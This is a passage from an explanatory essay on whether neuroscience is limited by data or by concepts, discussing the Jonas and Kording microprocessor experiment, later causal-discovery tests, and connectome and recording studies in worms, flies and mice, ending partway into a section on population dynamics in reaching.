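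They chose the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, the Atari video game console. Engineers from the Visual6502 project had removed the chip's casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches, connect. This map of connections was the chip's connectome. The engineers also wrote a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of noise-free data a second.

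Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that connects the joystick, so the researchers observed only the chip starting them up.

The known answer is the account computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to an arithmetic unit that adds them. It keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard tools of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this hierarchy.

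### The wiring and the "Donkey Kong transistor"

They had already tried one tool on the chip in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their position and connections. They ran it on a region of the chip with three registers. One of the groups it found contained transistors that store a value. Two others mostly reversed a signal, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. The 2014 paper presented this as a success, because a computer architect would recognise the groups. In 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive", since it left them far from knowing how the processor works. Both judgments are reasonable, because sorting parts by role is an achievement but doesn't explain how the parts compute anything together.

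To imitate lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on, then checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Damage to 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three. Damage to another 200 stopped two games, and damage to 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly out.)

The chip's designers did not reserve any transistor for a particular game, though the usual logic of lesion studies would label some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors." A fault in ordinary arithmetic can stop one game but not another. Suppose damage makes an adder lose the 1 it should carry from the sixteens column to the thirty-twos column. A game that adds 20 and 20 while starting up will get 8 instead of 40, and may crash. A game that only adds 5 and 8 will still get 13 and start normally, because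 that sum doesn't need the carry. The damaged part would look specific to the first game, although its job is to carry a digit.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains the mistake in the same way. The transistors do general jobs, such as storing values or decoding instructions, and one program may use a particular transistor while another does not. The experimenter would be right that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but wrong to conclude that the transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording doubted that their list would stay the same if they tested more games. A neurologist who finds that a patient has lost one ability and kept two others could make the same mistake, because she has tested only a few of the things the damaged area might do.

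### Recordings of the chip at work

To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike. The switching rates of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. In a brain, they would look like cells that represent brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they plotted had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. They thought the correlation probably arose because the game had moved from one stage to another. If a game shows a dark screen while it loads and a bright one while it moves objects around, any transistor that helps to move objects will appear tuned to bright pixels.

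They then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs had little or no correlation, which suggested that the transistors acted independently, but predictions that assumed independence failed badly for the group. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in nervous systems, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But the chip's parts interact very simply and still produced much the same statistics. Since such different systems can produce this pattern, it cannot show which kind of system a researcher is studying.

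To study regional rhythms, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching in several areas of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined voltage of many nearby cells. Each area had its own rhythms, and the balance of slow and fast fluctuations resembled that in brain signals. Some researchers take that balance as a sign that the brain organises itself to stay near a tipping point between order and disorder, but Jonas and Kording saw little reason to believe this of a processor. They regarded the particular rhythms as by-products of the computation, and said they had expected them to be more sharply defined.

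Granger causality did better. It tests whether the past of one signal, *X*, helps predict another signal, *Y*, beyond what *Y*'s own past already predicts. In the simplest version, an analyst fits

*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a Y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b X*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

and checks whether including *X* makes the errors smaller. The word "causality" promises too much, since a falling barometer helps predict rain without causing it. Jonas and Kording applied a longer version of the test to the regional averages. It correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the number the chip is working on. But in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the textbook would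 not know which arrows to believe.

Finally, they used the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation is a method that describes a large table of activity as a mixture of a few shared patterns. In symbols, it looks for *W* and *H*, with no negative entries, such that

*X* ≈ *WH*,

where *X* is the table, *H* holds the patterns over time and *W* shows how much of each pattern every transistor has. With six patterns, they found two that followed opposite phases of the chip's clock, and one that followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

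Researchers who found patterns like these in a brain would probably consider the analysis a success, and the patterns do correspond to real and important signals. But the clock signal is the same whatever the chip is calculating. Jonas and Kording could name the patterns only because they compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. They had also chosen the number of patterns by hand, settling on six because the results were easiest to interpret. Neuroscientists who explain brain areas through shared patterns of activity need a further argument that the patterns do the computing rather than merely accompany it.

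### What the experiment showed

The experiment became famous for a broader claim than its data support. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) noted that The Economist had called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover. Jonas and Kording themselves concluded that standard methods, which they had used naively, gave results surprisingly like those from real brains. But even with complete data, the methods fell well short of a satisfying understanding. They inferred that current methods may also fail on the brain, however much data neuroscientists collect.

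Jonas and Kording went further in their introduction, where they wrote that the experiment suggests unlimited data are "in no way sufficient" for a real understanding of the brain. This is true if it means that data still have to be interpreted, but it would be wrong if it meant that the chip's data lacked the answer. The wiring was complete enough to run the games, and an engineer who knows what an adder looks like could search for one in it. The experiment therefore counts strongly against the belief they set out to test, that large datasets and advanced algorithms will by themselves lead to fundamental insights. But it leaves open whether another method could have found the answer in the same data. They acknowledged that their tools were classic ones from graduate courses, and that newer ones might add something.

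Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, raised a similar objection in Communications of the ACM. He agreed that data are necessary but not sufficient. But he pointed out that one group's failure with a microprocessor doesn't mean a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools and theories, will fail with the brain.

### Whether a chip is a fair stand-in for a brain

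A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Brains are also noisy, highly parallel and redundant enough that other cells can often take over after damage. Jonas and Kording listed most of these differences and warned against generalising too freely, but they argued that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. It does exactly the same thing every time, and it has one kind of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neurons.

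Redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret, so it is not a defense of the methods. If other cells take over after a lesion, an area that normally does important work can look useless. The neuroscientist Tyler Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which researchers found cells in larval zebrafish whose activity matched the fish's swimming, then destroyed small groups of them with a laser. The effects varied a great deal, and the fish swam more often after losing cells in one area that had seemed important for swimming.

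Benster still thinks that lesions may reveal more about brains than about chips. A damaged chip tends to either run or crash, while a damaged brain tends to behave a little differently, which can be a useful clue. Part of the contrast arose because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether the first picture appeared. A transistor that mattered later in the game, perhaps for keeping score, would have counted as having no effect.

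Some methods probably do suit brains better than they suit microprocessors. When a binary counter goes from 7 to 8, all four of its digits change, from 0111 to 1000, but when it goes from 8 to 9, only one does. The number of digits that switch is therefore a very poor measure of how much the count has changed. Many neurons respond more smoothly, firing a little more as a stimulus gets closer to the one they prefer, so averages and tuning curves preserve more of the information the neurons carry. In barn owls, researchers used recordings and anatomy to confirm how a circuit finds the direction of a sound. Jonas and Kording saw little reason to think that any of their methods would be more meaningful on a brain, which goes too far for tuning curves. But the owl researchers also had Jeffress's model, which suggested what the tuning might be for.

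### Whether better theories or experiments would have helped

Krakauer and colleagues blame the experiment's treatment of behaviour. They do not think that ten seconds of a game with no player counts as behaviour. They argue that even a complete record of a person playing a whole game would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the objects on the screen, the scores and the responses to the joystick to learn what the chip had to do, and only then ask how the chip does it.

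This advice would help with parts of the problem. An engineer who watched a score rise would guess that something in the machine adds numbers, and could then look for an adder. But most of what makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall is in the program on the cartridge. A very good analysis of Donkey Kong would therefore explain its program better than it explained the chip, whose task is to carry out whatever instructions it receives, including those of software that has nothing to do with games. The engineer would be more likely to discover that task by swapping cartridges and seeing the same hardware play a different game. That is also an observation of behaviour, so Krakauer and colleagues could cite it in support of their view, but it depends on comparing tasks rather than analysing one closely.

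Jonas and Kording say that their lesions would also have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. If a program only added numbers, damage that made the sums wrong would point to the adder or to the parts that supply it with numbers. They knew such programs were possible, but they used games because neuroscientists can't isolate a single operation in an animal this way. In this respect, they tested the methods under the conditions neuroscientists face rather than the best conditions the chip allowed.

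Benster suggests working up from small pieces. A researcher could apply voltages to one transistor and record its output, then do the same for small groups until she had worked out the logic gates, and then for whole circuits such as an adder. With the wiring diagram, she might arrive at a hierarchy that an engineer would accept. Jonas and Kording did not try driving small groups of transistors this way. But the plan depends on knowing where each module begins and ends, and nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules as a chip does.

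Jonas and Kording name three things that would have helped: experiments that separate one computation from another, better theories and better methods of analysis. On theory, they say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They did not change any of the three while holding the others fixed, so their result cannot show which mattered most. It is evidence that more of the same data would not have helped, and so evidence against the data-limited view for systems like this one. Concluding that neuroscience is method-limited would also require evidence that a better method could succeed with the same concepts and experiments.

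There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that one method could work for everything. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, follow Lazebnik in thinking that someone who understands a system can fix it. By their definition, a person has reverse-engineered a circuit if she can find the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some other way she wants. She must work from a short description of the circuit, so she cannot store a full simulation and try every possible change.

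Gurushankar and Grover prove that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can reverse-engineer every circuit. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can work out, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property (unless all programs share the property or none do). This limits all-purpose methods but has little bearing on any particular system. Gurushankar and Grover give examples of small networks that someone could reverse-engineer, including a toy version of the brain's reward network. A chip with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so the theorem does not rule out reverse-engineering it either. Neuroscientists may need different methods for different circuits, and some idea of what a circuit does before they choose a method.

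### Later tests on systems with known answers

Jonas and Kording wanted others to test methods on the chip and similar systems before applying them to brains. Researchers have since tested methods this way for the narrower problem of finding which parts of a system affect which others. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) examined attempts to infer connections between neurons from their activity. A recurrent network is one in which signals travel round loops, as they do in much of the brain. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) says that in such networks the inferred connections will be systematically wrong however much data researchers collect, even if they record every neuron.

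The cause is a mismatch between how the network really behaves and what the statistical method assumes. Suppose neuron A drives B, B drives C, and A has no direct connection to C. The activity of A and B has a correlation of 0.8, as does that of B and C. The correlation between A and C is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and a good method will see that B accounts for all of it. Now suppose that B's recorded activity follows a curve where the method assumes a straight line, so that its correlations with A and C come out at only 0.7. B now seems to account for only 0.49 of the 0.64. The standard formula for the correlation that remains gives

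(0.64 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.29,

and the method draws a connection from A to C that does not exist. More data would only make the analyst more confident of it. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) describes this kind of error as typical when variables are strongly correlated, and the mismatch that causes it as inevitable in the real world.

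Das and Fiete propose to fix this with a different experiment. Researchers would briefly suppress the network with a simple input and record its activity while it was still far from its usual state, presumably before signals had time to travel round the loops. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits are affected by systematic errors* (2020), they suggested that simple correlations from such recordings could reveal connections better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings. Here a method failed on complete data, but changing how researchers collect the data would help more than a cleverer algorithm.

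In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) used the 6502 again to test whether a better method could get more information from ordinary recordings. They first needed to know which transistors affect which others. The wiring diagram doesn't show the direction of influence, so they disturbed each transistor that behaved differently from the rest and noted which others changed within half a clock tick. They repeated this at 320 points in Donkey Kong. The effects varied from moment to moment. One transistor affected many others at one point and hardly any at another, although the wiring stayed the same.

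They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to tell from undisturbed recordings of two transistors whether one affects the other. They trained it on one half of the chip and tested it on the other half, at times not used in training. They scored each method by average precision, which is high when the pairs a method ranks as most likely to be causal are causal. A perfect score is 1. Causal pairs are rare. In one stretch of the recording, about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, so guessing would score about 0.01.

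| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The transformer did almost as well on the two games left out of its training. A more common score, the chance that a method ranks a random causal pair above a random non-causal one, makes the older methods look much better. On Donkey Kong, correlation scored 0.87 by this measure and the transformer 0.97. A method that ranked all 300 causal pairs somewhere in its top 3,000 would score above 0.92, even though nine out of ten pairs in that group would not be causal.

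This is the clearest evidence from the chip that methods can be the limit. The undisturbed recordings contained far more information about cause and effect than the standard methods extracted. But Wang and Kording could train the better method only because they had disturbed thousands of transistors and recorded the results, and neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain. The method also identifies only causal pairs. Jonas and Kording had started with the complete wiring and still could not identify the registers and adders from it, and a complete list of causal pairs would leave much of that work to do.

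The chip has since become a standard test case. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a review, lists it among the datasets for testing methods of finding causes. The review also describes Causal Chambers, which produce measurements from physical experiments with known causes. Unlike the chip's data, these measurements contain natural noise.

Wang and Kording ran a similar test on simulated brain scans, in which the programmers had set the connections between areas. Their trained network scored about 0.9 in most cases, while the other methods stayed below 0.5. It did worse on three simulations whose activity was unlike anything in its training data. For a real brain, researchers would have to train such a network on simulations, or on the few circuits they have already mapped and disturbed. They would not know how closely either resembles the circuit they want to explain.

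## Whether complete maps and recordings have brought understanding

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the closest biological equivalent of the microprocessor, because researchers have an almost complete wiring diagram of it and can now switch on its neurons one at a time. They also have the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, and very large maps and recordings from mice. If a shortage of data is the main limit on neuroscience, scientists should now understand these animals' brains much better than they did before. In some cases they do, but how much the data helped has depended a good deal on what they already knew about the circuit.

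### The worm's wiring and its signals

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a map of the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons. The map helped researchers answer specific questions, such as how the worm backs away from a touch. They could look up which cells linked the touch receptors to the muscles, then kill those cells with a laser to check. But nobody could work out from the map how the worm behaves in general.

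One reason is that a wiring map leaves out a lot. Researchers cannot always tell from a synapse's appearance whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly and quickly it acts. Connections change with experience. Neurons also affect other neurons they have no synapse with, by releasing chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells (extrasynaptic signalling).

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how closely signals between the worm's neurons match its wiring. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active, then stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while filming the rest of the head. From 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 passed a strict statistical test for whether stimulating one neuron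 reliably changed the activity of the other. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response.

A signal can reach a neuron by several routes, so the researchers compared these results with a simulation of the network rather than with a list of synapses. They used synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to respond more, but across all pairs the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. When they let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every known connection, the fit improved but was still poor.

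Extrasynaptic signalling, in which neurons release chemicals that drift to other neurons, explains part of the gap. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet three types of neuron responded strongly to it when they should not have responded at all. In mutant worms that have trouble releasing many of these chemicals, those responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, often about as fast as other pairs.

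The simulation's own assumptions may account for some of the remaining mismatch, since the fit was poor even in the mutants. A limitation of the experiment is that the engineered worms crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed, and the researchers held them still during recording. But the atlas predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did, so its results were not just an oddity of one strain.

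Biologists already knew about extrasynaptic signalling and which gene to disable to reduce it. But they had not measured how much it mattered on short timescales, and they could not have worked this out from the 1986 wiring map alone. The atlas describes how activity in one cell affects another in immobilized worms, but it still does not explain how a worm finds food.

### The fly's feeding circuit

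*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) presents the FlyWire consortium's map of a whole adult fly brain, with about 130,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Given the experience with the worm's wiring diagram, one might have expected little success in predicting neural activity from the fly's.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried it with one of the simplest models of a neuron that is still biologically plausible. In the model, each neuron's voltage *v* follows

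d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*,

where *V*<sub>rest</sub> is −52 millivolts, *g* is the input from other neurons and *T* sets how quickly the voltage changes. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Each spike then raises or lowers *g* in the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses. Whether it raises or lowers *g* depends on the chemical the neuron probably releases. The researchers took every other number from earlier work and adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse.

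The researchers focused on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 versions, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Shiu and colleagues report that experiments agreed with 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could test. This figure makes the model look a little better than it is. Of those predictions, 106 were about whether activating one type of cell would make a fly extend its proboscis. Only 14 types did, so answering "no" every time would have been right 87 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent for the model. The model's positive predictions are more impressive. It predicted that 11 types would cause extension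 and 10 did, whereas 11 types chosen at random would have included one or two that did. It was right on 84 per cent of the other 58 predictions.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. In a separate circuit, which makes flies groom their antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell. The model correctly predicted that only one group would activate the cell strongly. Silencing three inhibitory neurons in the model let the other group activate it too, which suggests that inhibition normally stops that group, though nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly.

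The model missed a cell type that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell, because the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also missed a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that are also involved in the worm's extrasynaptic signalling.

The researchers got these results without a theory of feeding, but they needed to know which cells taste sugar and which motor neuron moves the mouth. Physiologists had spent years finding that out. The results are also little evidence that the same approach would work for circuits far from the senses and muscles, where nobody knows what to stimulate or measure.

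### Reading function from the map

Krakauer doubted that researchers could get hypotheses from patterns of connections. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections in the fly's visual system to predict that six types of cell respond to the orientation of visual stimuli and help the fly see shapes. He offered these predictions for others to test. They make Krakauer's doubt look too strong, although Seung could recognise the pattern partly because physiologists had described orientation-sensitive cells in mammals decades earlier.

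Other analyses of the same map conflict. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) notes that earlier work had found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread through the whole brain. Its own analysis found that small, largely independent groups of neurons best describe the activity, so stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. A short path may carry a strong signal or almost none, so choosing between these interpretations requires stimulation experiments like those Randi and colleagues did in the worm.

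A map of one fly's brain may also be wrong about another's. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (2024) compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses were highly consistent, but the exact strengths varied surprisingly. The most common type of cell in a region needed for memory was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. Comparing the two maps showed researchers which details of the first they could rely on, so more of the same data was useful in this case.

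### Motion detection and what wiring leaves open

The fly's motion-detecting system is a better test of how data and theory work together, because researchers tried to predict its activity with and without a theory of its task. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, built from earlier, partial maps of the fly's visual system. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which reduced the number of unknown quantities to 734. They set these by training the model to detect motion in film clips, without any recordings of neural activity.

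They then compared the model with 26 published studies. Together, the ten best of their 50 trained versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and identified the well-known cells that detect the direction of motion. When they kept the wiring but skipped the training, the model still predicted light and dark preferences well but did badly on direction. When they trained it with only the connections between cell types, and not the detailed wiring, its predictions were poor. So the researchers needed both the map and a statement of what the circuit is for. Marr would have recognised that statement as a theory of the task, though a thin one, because it specifies that flies detect motion but not how they do it.

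Even together, the map and the task did not determine how every cell type would respond. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. All 50 versions had the same wiring, but T4c preferred upward motion in some, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The upward versions performed best on average, but their error was less than half a per cent lower than that of the downward versions.

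*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this problem in general. One artificial network, the "teacher", stood for a brain, and a second, the "student", was trained to reproduce its activity. Both had the same wiring, but the student's neurons and synapses had different properties, since a connectome does not show these. The study found that the wiring is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task.

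A two-neuron circuit shows why. Suppose neurons A and B excite each other, and each passes on a fraction *g* of the signal it receives. After a brief pulse, the signal returns to A at *g*<sup>2</sup> of its original strength. If *g* is 0.5, the signal falls to a quarter, then a sixteenth, with each round trip, and soon fades. If *g* is 1, it keeps circulating. The wiring is the same in both cases, but only the second circuit stores a memory of the pulse. An experimenter who recorded only A could work out *g* and then predict B.

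Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that this last step also works in larger networks. In a talk for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), they said that recording a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and that their theory can be used to identify the most useful neurons to record. The fly model gave a similar result. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the versions in which T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, two other cell types also had the correct preferences for light or dark.

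This result weakens the case for recording every neuron, at least where a connectome exists. It also makes the connectome more valuable, because having one lets each recording reveal something about many unrecorded cells. How far the result applies to real brains is less certain, because the student in these experiments had the right kind of model for its teacher. A model of a worm that left out extrasynaptic signalling would be the wrong kind, and a few recordings might not fix it.

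### The fly's compass

The theory of the fly's sense of direction came well before the map of its neurons. In the 1980s, physiologists studying rats found neurons that fire when the animal faces a particular way. In the 1990s, theorists suggested how a network could keep track of that direction. For example, eight groups of cells could form a ring, with each group representing a direction 45 degrees from the next. Each group excites its neighbours and inhibits groups further away, so only one patch of the ring can stay active at a time. That patch represents the animal's heading, and it persists in the dark. When the animal turns, a second set of cells, with connections shifted one place round the ring, moves the patch.

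In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman filmed a patch of activity like this in the fly, moving round a structure that is physically ring-shaped. Researchers later found cells with the shifted connections that the theory required. Shiu and colleagues note that another group accurately reproduced the moving patch of activity with a spiking model similar to theirs. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* (2024), Garner, Kind and colleagues used a newer wiring map to predict what the fly's navigation system receives from its eyes.

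Someone who found the shifted connections without knowing the theory might have noticed a neat pattern but had no idea what it did. The theory lets researchers explain what the circuit computes, how, and which cells do each part. This explanation comes closer to Marr's standard of understanding than anything researchers have learned from the worm's map.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

Researchers have linked wiring to activity in a single mouse. The MICrONS project produced the map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex described earlier, and its main results appeared in Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Before mapping the wiring, the team showed the mouse natural videos and measured the responses of more than 70,000 neurons over 14 sessions, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response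 to new stimulus types* (2025). Matching cells between the recordings and the electron microscope images is difficult, and *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* reports nearly 12,000 matched neurons.

Researchers could not compare all these neurons directly, because they had recorded them in different sessions. They trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response to a video. The network described each neuron by which part of the scene it responds to and which features it responds to there. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, then found that neurons with similar feature preferences are more likely to connect to each other, within and between visual areas.

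Physiologists had already found this tendency in the primary visual cortex, and it fits Hebb's idea that cells that are active together strengthen their connections. The map extended the finding to more areas and made it more precise. It did not explain what the cortex computes with these connections, and many of the neurons' inputs come from outside the mapped block.

### Decision signals across the mouse brain

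The International Brain Laboratory's decision map covers far more of the mouse brain, but does not show how neurons are connected. Its 12 recording laboratories inserted 699 probes and found that some signals were much more widespread than others. Meshulam and colleagues could use activity in almost any area they analysed to tell whether the mouse had just received a reward, and activity in 163 of 201 areas to estimate how fast the wheel was turning. Signals about the picture on the screen were much rarer. Only about 0.5 per cent of neurons distinguished a picture on the left from one on the right once the analysis accounted for the mouse's choice and other variables.

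Those corrections matter because the mice chose correctly on about 81 per cent of trials. An analyst could therefore name the side of the picture about 81 per cent of the time from an area whose neurons signalled only the choice. The reward signal has a similar problem, because mice lick when they get water. In many areas the activity after a reward rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with licking, so much of what looks like a response to reward may reflect licking instead. Meshulam and colleagues suggest separating reward from licking by stimulating the brain's dopamine system, which would provide a reward without licking.

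When planning the project, Abbott and colleagues expected the recordings to reveal how and where decision signals change over time and interact across regions. The map gave good information about where and when signals appeared. Visual signals reached the first visual areas within about 40 milliseconds and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after about 100. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the hindbrain, which few researchers had studied in this kind of decision. The map was less informative about how regions interact. A Granger analysis found strong links between areas in every major part of the brain, mostly running in both directions, and the same kind of analysis had produced both correct and false links on the microprocessor.

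In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two new probes to record through 3,072 channels at once in mice trained to make complicated sequences of licks. They could decode details of the movements from more than 20 regions. Recording simultaneously avoids the drawbacks of pooling separate sessions, but researchers would still need silencing experiments to find out which regions matter for the movements.

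### Which side the cases favour

The feeding circuit is the best case for collecting data first. Researchers added a generic model of a neuron to a map that was not made to study feeding, and correctly predicted things they had not expected. The worm also supports the data-limited view, if "better data" can include a different kind of data, because no theory had predicted which pairs of neurons communicate without synapses. But the worm is strong evidence that a complete wiring diagram is not enough, since researchers had one for 37 years before the atlas showed how poorly it predicted the worm's signals.

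The compass example largely, but not fully, supports putting concepts first. Theorists proposed the ring without a complete map or a recording of every neuron, but they were trying to explain recordings from rats, so they had data before they had a theory.

When Lappalainen and colleagues removed either the task or the detailed wiring from their model of motion detection, its predictions got worse, so this case does not show that either data or concepts are the main limit. A laboratory that has only a good wiring map or only a good account of the task would gain most from the one it lacks.

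The mouse decision map does not yet settle whether data or concepts are the limit. People who want more data can point out that nobody has the wiring between the recorded neurons and that most of the areas still need silencing experiments. Advocates of better concepts can reply that, with a sharper theory, experimenters would have known which areas to silence first.

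## Neural population dynamics and whether large datasets can produce new concepts

Someone who thinks neuroscience should collect data first could reply that large recordings may themselves supply the missing theory. The best candidate for such a theory is population dynamics, in which researchers describe how the joint activity of many neurons changes over time instead of asking what each neuron represents. If this idea grew out of large recordings, a field short of concepts could get more by collecting more data.

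### Population activity as a moving point

An experimenter can write the measured firing rates of *N* neurons as a list of *N* numbers, the state vector *x*, and treat the list as a point in a state space, which has one axis for each neuron. If two neurons fire at 10 and 30 spikes a second, their state is the point (10, 30) on an ordinary graph. As the rates change, the point moves along a path called a trajectory.

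The theory proposes a rule for how the point moves:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *u*.

Here *f*(*x*) is how fast and in what direction the network's own connections change the activity when it is at *x*, and *u* is input from outside the network. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* gives the simplest version, in which time advances in steps and each new state is a weighted sum of the previous state and the input.

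The rule relates the population's activity to its activity a moment earlier, whereas a tuning curve relates one neuron's firing to something outside the brain. If the rule is right, a neuron may look tuned to reach direction only because of the population's position in its state space.

Researchers can't picture a space with 100 axes, so they look for a smaller space inside it. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the recorded points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* notes that activity during a task often stays within a space that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Researchers call this smaller space, which may be flat or curved, a neural manifold.

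One common measure of the number of dimensions is the participation ratio,

(λ<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / (λ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + λ<sub>*N*</sub><sup>2</sup>),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Suppose four neurons have components with variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1. The ratio is 10<sup>2</sup> / (16 + 16 + 1 + 1), or 100/34, which is about 2.9 dimensions. It would be 4 if all the variances were equal, and 1 if all the variation lay along a single direction.

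### Rotations during reaching

Neurons in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, are hard to describe with tuning curves. A neuron may fire most for leftward reaches while a monkey is preparing to move, then most for rightward reaches during the movement. On average, a neuron's preference during preparation barely predicts its preference during movement.

Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, looked for a simpler pattern in the whole population. Four monkeys prepared a reach, waited for a signal and then moved a hand to a target on a screen. Each of the nine datasets covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach, some of them curving round barriers. For 200 milliseconds around the start of the movement, the researchers reduced the activity to its six main components and fitted a rule that allows only rotation. In two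 dimensions the rule is

d*x*<sub>1</sub>/d*t* = −ω*x*<sub>2</sub>, d*x*<sub>2</sub>/d*t* = ω*x*<sub>1</sub>.

The point always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, so it circles at a steady rate ω.

The activity did rotate, for about one to one and a half turns, and in the same direction whether the monkey reached left or right, in a straight line or a curve. The plane with the strongest rotation accounted for 28 per cent of the variance on average, and two or three such planes together accounted for 50 to 70 per cent. The rotation was a surprise because reaching is not rhythmic like swimming or walking.

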